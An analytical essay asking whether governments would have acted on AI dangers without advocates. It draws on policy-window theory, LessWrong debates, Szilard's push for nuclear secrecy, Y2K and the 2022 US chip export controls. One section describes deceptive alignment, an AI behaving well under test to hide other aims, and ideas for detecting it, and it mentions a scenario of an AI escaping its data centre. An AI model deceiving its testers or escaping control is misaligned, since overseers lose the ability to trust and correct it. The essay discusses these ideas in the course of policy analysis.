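It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a newspaper and a charity's annual report both quote the same official crediting the advocates, and her remark is three times as likely if the advocates mattered. An analyst who starts at 50 per cent should move to 75 per cent, but will reach 90 per cent by treating the two quotations as independent.

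### Prepared proposals and crises

Sceptics often argue that a crisis would have forced the government to act, whatever the advocates had written. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of US federal politics first published in 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon describes crises and advocates as dependent on each other. He argues that the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on and the political mood develop largely independently. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a "policy window", in which officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable solution and want to adopt it.

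These windows are short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many open but most close before anyone can use them. By the time a crisis has drawn officials' attention, it is too late to develop a proposal from scratch. Successful advocates therefore write theirs in advance and circulate it until specialists and officials have revised it and grown used to it. Then they wait for a suitable problem to attach it to, as Kingdon's surfers wait for a big wave.

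If Kingdon is right, advocates and shocks are complements, meaning each does more when the other is present. In the earlier example, the rule needed security officials and either advocates or a shock, and removing the advocates changed nothing. On Kingdon's account, the rule needs the officials, the advocates' prepared proposal and a shock. Under the simple test, the advocates then get full credit instead of none, and their Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

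The date when the measure would have been adopted without the advocates also changes. Suppose officials would need six months to write their own proposal, but their superiors lose interest after three. Without the advocates' paper, the government misses its chance and has to wait for the next crisis. If that comes four years later, a paper that saved six months of work has brought the measure forward by four years.

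This argument assumes that no other usable proposal was ready, but technology companies prepare proposals too. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and lobby for the results. If officials would otherwise have used a company's proposal, the advocates changed the measure's content but not its date. An investigator should therefore ask what other proposals were available when the crisis came.

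Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that crises do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. Their effect depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to respond. So a crisis that led to a measure in one country could fail to do so in another where nobody had prepared.

Kingdon's account is weak as evidence because its terms are flexible enough to fit almost any case. Once a measure has passed, someone can always describe the months before as an open window. A fair test would identify windows without knowing which of them led to anything. The account also fits some settings better than others. Cairney, drawing on later studies, finds that in smaller governments and specialised policy areas, individuals can sometimes help create the opportunity instead of waiting for it. A technical rule that a handful of officials write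 may be closer to that case than to a health bill in Congress.

### How the evidence misleads

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt doubt that anyone can reliably assess a single campaign. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), they compare two American campaigns. Health care reform became law in 2010 after decades of research, coalition-building and expensive campaigning. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions also campaigned for more than a decade, with an agreed strategy, the backing of large businesses and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck".

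A historian who studied only health reform would find a persuasive chain from the early research to the law, and might credit the law's passage to tactics that the losing campaign had also used. Most campaigns fail, according to Teles and Schmitt, so a study that includes only successes will exaggerate how often advocacy works. It will also exaggerate how often institutions act, because a gap that nobody filled leaves no rule or announcement to study. Chip controls, model security and government testing all arrived in some form, so even good evidence about them can show only what happened in each case, not how likely institutions are to fill the next gap.

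Testimony can also mislead, because advocates have reasons to overstate their influence and officials may play it down. Teles and Schmitt say that asking the advocates' peers helps only somewhat, because groups competing for money may judge one another too harshly and friends may be too generous. Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or matches a document written at the time.

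Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluation takes trained judgement, like that of an intelligence analyst piecing together unreliable sources. They want funders to judge organisations over long periods rather than judge single campaigns. This is sensible advice for deciding whom to fund, but it doesn't show when a particular rule would have been adopted without advocates. *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply in the same magazine, proposes a framework that rates projects on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. A common list makes it easier to see where two experts disagree, but neither expert can observe what would have happened without the project.

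Hindsight distorts even honest judgements. In December 1912, the German Kaiser met with his military leaders. Some historians, who learned of the meeting only in the 1960s, took it as a sign of a plot to start a major war. Critics reply that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean. Anyone who knows that war came in 1914 will find the plot easier to believe in than a listener would have in 1912. Similarly, a measure that has passed can look inevitable, which leads people to estimate too early a date for when it would have passed without advocates, and an advocate's vague warning can look like a detailed plan.

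Forecasts that people wrote down before a measure passed help somewhat, because they show how likely the measure seemed at the time. Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 warning about a shortage of security specialists is one such forecast, although they were also trying to persuade people to enter the field.

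## Do institutions respond to AI dangers without being pressed?

People were debating whether institutions would deal with AI's dangers on their own years before any government restricted chips or tested models because of those dangers, so hindsight did not influence their answers. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who later co-wrote the warning about security specialists, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. He asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether the world's "elites", meaning its leading decision-makers, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without the special efforts that some of his colleagues thought necessary.

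### Muehlhauser's question

Muehlhauser set out a hopeful three-step argument, which he credited to Carl Shulman and did not endorse. The steps are that visible signs will probably appear before AI becomes dangerous, that elites would probably respond to such signs with safety measures, and that those measures would probably be enough.

There were some reasons to expect institutions to respond to AI dangers without being pressed. Performance in fields such as computer vision and speech had mostly improved smoothly, which made a sudden leap less likely. Governments had dealt with the risk of asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, and selfish leaders have more reason to prevent an AI catastrophe than to cut emissions. Leaders could also find competent advisers by crude signs such as Nobel prizes.

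But all three steps have to hold, and if each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of that is only about 51 per cent. Muehlhauser doubted each step. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10 per cent. He thought elites often failed to act despite plenty of warning, and had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. He also expected their measures on AI to fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), his answer was "probably not".

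The follow-up also included other people's opinions, but did not claim they were representative. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic. He pointed out that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used, although more than 10,000 existed, and that even people who care nothing for the distant future would want to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. Paul Christiano, also optimistic, expected developers to meet a series of control problems, each only slightly harder than the last. He thought that wherever control was unsatisfactory, developers would have about as much economic reason to improve it as to make their systems more capable.

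Two of the pessimists did not expect elites to ignore the danger. The economist James Miller thought that rival countries might understand it and still race, because each would want to go fast whatever it expected the other to do. The cryptographer Wei Dai predicted that institutions would respond by default, but in a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" that would probably come too late to help.

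Forum users who answered Sinick said the nuclear record was less reassuring than it looked. The Cold War included several close calls, and low-ranking people had prevented some of the worst outcomes by not passing alarming information to their superiors. Sinick agreed about the close calls but still thought things had gone better than most people would have predicted. He also argued that advocacy in general can't reduce a risk by much, even a high one, if people would do roughly as well as anyone could hope without it. So somebody can believe that AI is very dangerous and that campaigning about it achieves little.

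### Do forecasters underrate how people react?

In 2016 Stefan Schubert, another LessWrong contributor, suggested that forecasters systematically predict disasters as if nobody will do anything to prevent them, a mistake he called "sleepwalk bias". Marx expected the ruling classes to let a revolution happen. Later writers predicted that the world would run out of resources, and others that computers would fail in the year 2000. In most of these cases, Schubert argued, a catastrophe might have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

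He offered two explanations. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also mix predictions of what will happen with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, so a warning that prompts people to act can later look like a failed prediction.

Schubert's examples may not be representative. One reader suggested testing the idea by gathering a representative sample of past warnings and seeing how many disasters followed, though this would be hard to do. Readers also offered counterexamples, such as climate change, the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. People who live after a disaster may also underestimate it because they never knew what was lost. Much of this is compatible with Schubert's modest claim that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh. He also accepted that sleepwalking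 is more likely when people can't see a danger in time or can't act once they have seen it.

His argument leaves open who acts. When a society averts a disaster, the people who worked hard to avert it often include those who warned of it. A long list of averted disasters would be evidence that somebody usually responds, but institutions could still have responded only after years of pressure from advocates. Schubert said it would be dangerous to use his argument as a reason to work less on the largest risks.

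### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a reason to expect inaction even from people who can see the danger. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he discusses an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone acted 75 per cent of the time, but students in groups acted much less often. He attributes this to fear of looking foolish in front of the others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

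Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky claimed that no event before AGI arrives would make it socially safe to act as if AGI were near. Leading researchers had said they would be convinced if they knew how to build AGI with their current tools, no longer found their own work difficult, or were deeply impressed by how smart their systems were. He thought all of these would come too late. People who wait for an alarm will act when it is "too late to help much, in the best case", according to the passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

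The claim is much more plausible if AI arrives suddenly. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team that makes a few discoveries and then, in a basement, builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He expected the AI's abilities to explode within weeks or hours. In that scenario the public sees nothing alarming until the end, so institutions have nothing to respond to. If AI instead improves over years, in products that millions of people use, somebody might raise the alarm at many points along the way.

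Gradual progress doesn't completely refute Yudkowsky, because each new system may look only a little more worrying than the last, and people who stayed calm about one may stay calm about the next. But events have gone against the strong version of his claim. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a public statement that mentioned the risk of extinction from AI. After that, a cautious official or professor could say the same with little embarrassment. But the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded by people worried about catastrophic risk, organised the statement.

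### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

By November 2023, governments had done enough about AI for someone to argue from evidence. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) began with the assumption of an "inattentive humanity", which he found in many stories about AI disasters. In these stories, humanity does almost nothing about the danger unless a small group of advocates intervenes.

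One of his examples was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn. In it, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and another AI tries to escape from its data centre, but the public forgets these events as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more. He expected them to be far more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

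Barnett thought the events of 2023 had proved Schubert right. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit on AI safety, and Congress had held a hearing, even though AI was still relatively harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett therefore expected governments to do more as AI became more powerful, with stricter and broader regulation.

The activity had followed a series of impressive advances in language models. He argued that this timing strongly suggested that the advances had prompted it, rather than "any special push from EAs" (effective altruists).

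Barnett extended the argument to "deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well under test to hide other aims. Many advocates considered this problem too subtle for governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing that was robust to it. Barnett disagreed, writing that governments often take advice from well-informed experts and that a gradual increase in AI's abilities would give researchers time to demonstrate and study deception. He also thought it natural for people to care about not being killed by AI.

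He therefore estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. His examples of detection methods included running a model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its weights, and using a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that any of these would be foolproof.

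Because he expected substantial regulation in any case, he advised advocates to try to improve it and worry less about whether it would happen. He feared hasty rules more than no rules, and cited the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from getting around digital locks even when they had no intention of infringing copyright. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography. He also wanted advocates to look for problems that governments would not solve by default, such as the possibility that the values of AI systems will drift over a long period.

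In the comments, Barnett said that his main target was public advocacy, and that rules could be strict even if fewer than 10 per cent of Americans considered AI the most important issue in 2028. His optimism therefore rests on officials and their advisers, and does not require a frightened public. In a later post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he worried that policy would err towards "too much regulation", and wrote that he would be content to give even AI systems with different values from ours some control of the future. Better evidence about how governments behave would therefore not settle all of his disagreement with the advocates, because some of it is about what rules are for.

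### "Did not 'just happen'"

In the main reply to Barnett, a commenter wrote that these measures "did not 'just happen'" but took hard work by many people, much of it from the AI safety community. The commenter drew the opposite lesson to Barnett's, that efforts to govern AI can succeed and advocates should do more of what had worked.

Barnett's argument from timing can't settle whether advocates made a difference. We should expect a burst of activity soon after ChatGPT if advocates had no influence, but on Kingdon's account of policy windows, we should also expect one if they had spent years preparing proposals for such a moment. Advocates also produced some of Barnett's evidence. Besides the statement on extinction, he listed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which came from the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with catastrophic risk.

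A better test is what governments do where advocates have little influence. Another commenter pointed out that China had already regulated some uses of AI and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before concern about extinction was widespread. But the commenter also thought this concern had shaped important parts of Biden's order, which would otherwise have dealt more with issues such as civil rights. If this is right, the advocates influenced what American policy covered more than when it was introduced.

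Barnett's reaction to the order fits this reading. According to *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he first saw only the official summary and thought the order had little to do with the issues that mattered, but he changed his mind after reading the full text. He was evidently impressed by the detailed provisions, which are the part of a document that outside specialists have the best chance of influencing. Advocates may therefore have written some of the provisions that convinced him governments didn't need advocates.

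Barnett told his critics that he wanted people to set a higher standard for which problems deserve special effort, not to be complacent. Several of those who replied to him agreed that governments want to regulate AI and that the difficulty is getting them to do it well.

### The forecast in late 2026

As of October 2026, no federal law requires developers to test their most powerful models for deception. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Barnett had treated the order as a clear sign of progress.

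Barnett's forecast has more than eight of its eleven years left, so three years without such a rule should lower it only moderately. If the chance of adoption were the same every year, a forecast of 60 per cent in November 2023 would have fallen to about 49 per cent by now, and one of 90 per cent to about 82. His own estimate should have fallen by less, because he expected regulation to become stricter as AI became more capable, which makes adoption more likely in later years. The revocation counts more heavily against his broader view, because he expected the rules to accumulate.

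Even if Barnett's forecast comes true, it won't show whether advocates were necessary. Suppose Congress requires tests for deception in 2031, after researchers concerned about catastrophic risk have invented the tests, demonstrated the problem and briefed the committee. Barnett would have been right about the rule, but we would not know whether Congress would have adopted it without those researchers. His forecast also concerns whether governments adopt sensible requirements, and those requirements could still fail to catch a deceptive model.

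### Leo Szilard and nuclear secrecy

Muehlhauser had asked for historical cases that resembled AI, and MIRI published the researcher Katja Grace's study of one. The study concerns Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep knowledge of it from Nazi Germany. Like AI's early advocates, he predicted a dangerous technology and asked for precautions before most experts took the danger seriously. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's conclusions, which nobody had independently checked.

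Szilard filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. He warned officials that the reaction might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found secrecy alien to science. Szilard complained that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about AI in 2017.

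The British physicists were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. He was relying on a type of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and scientists did not discover fission, the reaction that makes a bomb possible, until the end of 1938. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, tells Grace that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary" and that he sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him. Institutions can't fund everyone who might be a visionary, and one that ignores an early warning may therefore be judging the evidence correctly, even if the warning later proves right.

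When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard again proposed secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" But by mid-March Fermi and Szilard had found that fission releases neutrons, which could sustain a chain reaction, and German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard's friends won promises of support from prominent British physicists and from a rival laboratory in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

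Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because they believed in open science, needed discoveries to attract funding, and doubted that everyone would honour a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An inaccurate American news release had also led them to think the important facts were already public. Weart suggests that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

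In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about it, and both governments began to support research. They responded quickly and without any pressure from Szilard, but they did so by starting work on a possible weapon, which he had been trying to prevent.

Secrecy also came about without Szilard in some countries. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted President Roosevelt to create a committee on uranium, and Szilard asked it to organise secrecy. He proposed a fund to compensate young physicists for the papers they would have to withhold. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that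 the scientists censor themselves, and the government did nothing.

Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. At his urging, the Columbia group held back a measurement showing that carbon could be used in one, and Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June Gregory Breit, a physicist whom Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner had alerted to the problem, used his position on the National Research Council to persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. The fall of France helped him. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

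Breit's committee needed both the shock and the preparation. Later in 1940, the US government created a defence research committee, which took over the uranium work and placed it under civilian secrecy. The country entered the war in December 1941. Without Szilard, American secrecy would probably have begun between those two events, so he sped it up by somewhere between a few months and a year and a half. He may also have changed how the secrecy worked, because, according to Wellerstein, the physicists' system of reviewing publications gradually became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

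### Did the secrecy matter?

Some sensitive discoveries fell within the months that Szilard gained. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many. His colleagues turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if the Columbia group had published its much lower measurement of graphite's absorption.

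Later research makes this less likely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany was held back more by a lack of pure graphite than by not knowing how few neutrons pure carbon absorbs. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and made graphite from it. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, and the best German graphite contained more of it than any graphite Fermi considered. The steel industry also needed the coke that Germany had. By February 1942 the German army knew that Bothe's sample contained boron, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Werner Heisenberg had also predicted in 1939 that pure carbon would absorb very little, and his figure matched the one the Columbia group withheld. Publishing that figure would have supported his theory, but Germany would still have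 lacked pure graphite. Turner's paper would have been of limited use too, since making plutonium requires a working reactor.

Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard could not have known this in 1940, and the efforts were worth making on the evidence he had.

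Szilard's most famous act, the 1939 letter to Roosevelt that he prepared with Einstein, may have mattered least. Many popular histories trace the Manhattan Project to the letter, but Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that the bomb might well have come at about the same time without it. Roosevelt had heard of fission before the letter, and by early 1941 his committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. British scientists had concluded that it would be much easier, and late that year their emissary convinced Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator with the power to take over the work. Wellerstein admits that nobody can be sure how history would have gone without one person, and he says that his interpretation is stronger than most.

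He also explains that the letter became famous because, after the war, the government inserted it into many early copies of its official report on the bomb. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his apparent approval helped to justify the weapon. In this case an institution exaggerated an outsider's influence to serve its own interests.

### The year-2000 bug

Schubert's example of the year 2000 problem supports his view better than Szilard's story does. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. They then spent heavily, and few important systems failed. Countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, so some of the repairs were probably unnecessary.

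Here a late response was good enough, for reasons specific to the problem. Everyone knew the exact deadline, whereas the British physicists who dismissed Szilard in 1935 had none. Each company had reason to pay for its own repairs because it would suffer from its own failures, and its programmers knew how to make them. The early warnings may have saved money for organisations that listened, but the deadline would have forced the rest to act anyway.

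## Would the United States have restricted chip exports to China anyway?

Several officials who designed the American chip rules of 7 October 2022 have since explained in interviews how they did it. Some had also published their ideas about chips before they joined the government, so readers can compare their advice with what they later did. Few other AI policy measures have left as much evidence of their origins.

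### What the rules did

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. One part of the rules restricted sales of these chips to China. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange condition excluded chips in video game consoles, which are powerful but work alone. Sellers needed a licence for chips that met both conditions, and officials applied a *presumption of denial*, meaning they expected to refuse. The ban covered the whole country, including the Chinese army, Chinese internet companies and American firms with data centres there.

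Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, describe another part of the rules, a ban on shipping China certain American equipment for making advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. The rules also stopped Americans from servicing such equipment in Chinese factories and cut off American components that Chinese firms would need to build their own.

The chip controls applied worldwide, but the equipment controls didn't. For chips, the government used the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every chip factory uses some American machines, so the government could claim authority over every advanced AI chip. For equipment, it restricted only American machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time. Rasser and Wolf warned that Japanese and Dutch companies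 could produce substitutes within months unless their governments adopted similar controls.

### Measures already under way

The first Trump administration had already developed most of the legal tools. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not buy controlled American goods without a licence. This had little effect, because suppliers said that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which allowed it to stop even the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling to the company. It also added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List. These details come from The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from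 the Biden and both Trump administrations.

*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) traces controls on equipment back further, to 2018, when American officials persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to Chinese factories. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that later argued for such controls, had not yet published anything, so it can't have prompted this first step.

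Officials had worried about Chinese military computing for even longer. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres bought them through shell companies and kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers. CSIS presents the country-wide ban of 2022 as a response to this kind of failure. If the government can't tell a military buyer from a civilian one, the only way to keep chips from the military is to stop selling them to anyone in China. That argument doesn't depend on any view about AI catastrophe.

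Congress had also told the government to control emerging technologies, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department during the first Trump administration, said that the act brought AI to the forefront. In GZERO Media's *The US, China, and chips*, an interview from Biden's last months in office, she called for broader rules than his administration had adopted. Other think tanks were interested in China's dependence on foreign chip technology. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) discussed it in the same month that CSET published a major paper on the subject.

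All this makes some further restriction likely, but not the particular rules of October 2022. Most of the earlier measures named particular companies or buyers, and officials had known since at least the Huawei episode how easily companies could get around them. The Commerce Department was also in no hurry. According to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, the department's export-control bureau fended off repeated demands from lawmakers for a master list of emerging technologies. The 2015 controls failed, but the government didn't try a country-wide ban until 2022.

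Experts were also divided. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, written before the 2022 rules, warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, opposed unilateral controls in *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership* (2020) and wanted the United States to act with other chip-producing countries. Sheehan describes a debate between people who wanted to damage Chinese capabilities immediately and people who feared that a ban would push Chinese chip designers, factories and toolmakers to work with one another, which they had little reason to do while they could buy better products abroad.

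### From Georgetown to the White House

CSET opened in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Matheny, is the clearest early advocate among the people involved, since he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. In September 2020 he urged a House committee to support allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission recommended export controls in its 2021 report.

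By then several people who had worked on these ideas had taken jobs at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and at the White House science office. Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan came from CSET, and Chris McGuire had led research at the commission. The Wire China reports that they were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition, before Biden took office. One former Commerce official said Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and several former officials described him as a key architect of the policy because he secured cooperation from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

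Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. McGuire said their work built on Trump's, in that the analysts had found a chokepoint in the supply chain and the Huawei case had shown that the government had the legal tools to use it.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI, while most of the government was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. Their belief came partly from research on *scaling laws*, which found that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. The group had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, he says, but the government was slow to act on it. At one meeting, somebody told him that "Professor Buchanan"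 had dealt with the theory and that the people in the room were dealing with practice.

Their superior, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, mattered as much as they did. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he says he created a new directorate for technology and national security and relied on staff who would press him on long-term projects such as chip controls. He could have hired other people to run the directorate. An incoming official who already wants to restrict chip technology will look for staff who have written about how to do it, so the presence of CSET's people is partly a result of the government's interest as well as a cause of it.

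The dates at least rule out the explanation that a crisis in 2022 produced the controls. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. He meant the foreign direct product rule, which the government used against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine two months later. Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan that August and the approaching release of Nvidia's H100 chip made officials more eager to act, which helps to explain why the rules came in October.

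### What CSET had recommended

CSET's advice on equipment was close to what the government did. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (Khan, 2019) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly control the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories without equipment from those three countries.

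But the match is weak evidence of influence, because the idea was not distinctive. The Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch since 2018. Anyone looking for a weak point in China's chip industry would also soon have found that three friendly countries made nearly all the chipmaking machines.

CSET's advice on the chips themselves was quite different from the rules. Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying foreign chips. They reasoned that if only democracies could make the best chips, those countries could refuse to sell them to particular buyers or for particular uses, such as weapons and surveillance. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommends barring advanced equipment from China but putting only "targeted" controls on chips. In October 2022 the government cut off China's access to both. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China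 that the complete end to AI chip sales was one of the biggest surprises.

The same people therefore helped carry out a policy that differed from what several of them had published. This may be partly because the strategy had changed along with their view of AI. In summer 2020 Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should worry less about data and more about computing power. If computing power in general is what matters, a chip in a commercial data centre matters almost as much as one in a weapons laboratory. The failure of targeted controls was another reason for broad controls. Flynn's advice against broad chip controls had also applied only until strict equipment controls were in place.

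This counts against the strongest public claim about CSET. In 2023 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, by Jacob Davis. Longtermists believe that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, and many of them worry about AI catastrophe. A follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, claims that the rules "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that White House officials in a position to shape the rules had worked at CSET and had written about using export controls to slow Chinese AI. Both facts are true, and they show that these officials had the opportunity and the general aim. But if CSET had directed the rules, the rules would presumably have followed its recommendations on chips. It is more plausible that former CSET staff were among the main designers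 of the rules, and that they changed their minds about chips or went further than their papers had.

### Why the officials wanted the rules

Preventing an AI catastrophe is not prominent among the reasons officials have given for the rules. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that AI would drive future military operations and that the United States wanted to keep its advantage. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" and that the government had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

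In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra says that developing language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that the use of chips in nuclear modelling and weapons design was easiest for people to understand. He adds that such uses were real but too small for export controls to affect much. So, at least for him, the public justification was accurate but was not the main reason. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the real purpose was economic competition.

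Chhabra and Buchanan expected very powerful AI well before most officials did. They wanted the United States to be ahead when it arrived, which is a different concern from fear of humans losing control of it. Matheny and CSET's funders count as early advocates, but it is doubtful that Chhabra does. He says he has been a "Cold War geek" since childhood, and he had worked on China at the Brookings Institution. He also credits Matt Pottinger, who worked on the first Trump administration's National Security Council, with starting the technological response to China in 2018 and 2019. That statement is among the more trustworthy in the record because it reduces Chhabra's own share of the credit.

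The advocates may have contributed by bringing such people together and paying them to study chips. Chhabra might well have reached the White House without CSET, but he would have been less likely to arrive with colleagues who understood the supply chain in detail and had spent a year or two thinking about computing power.

### Tightening in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia responded to the rules by designing two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, and still offered considerable computing power. In October 2023 the government banned their export to China. It dropped the data-exchange condition, lowered the limit on processing power and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Buchanan has said he would have used this last measure from the start if he could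 do it again.

During the debate over the 2023 update, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to The Wire China. The other three agencies and the White House rejected the proposal. Raimondo supported other parts of the update, including applying it to foreign branches of Chinese companies. But if Commerce had designed the policy alone, China would probably have kept access to considerably better AI chips.

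In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States by agreeing to restrict their own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment. American officials had been talking to both governments since Biden's inauguration without reaching an agreement, and had decided to act first to show that they were willing to bear costs themselves. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but that it was also obviously following the Americans. Neither country seems likely to have acted that winter if the United States had not.

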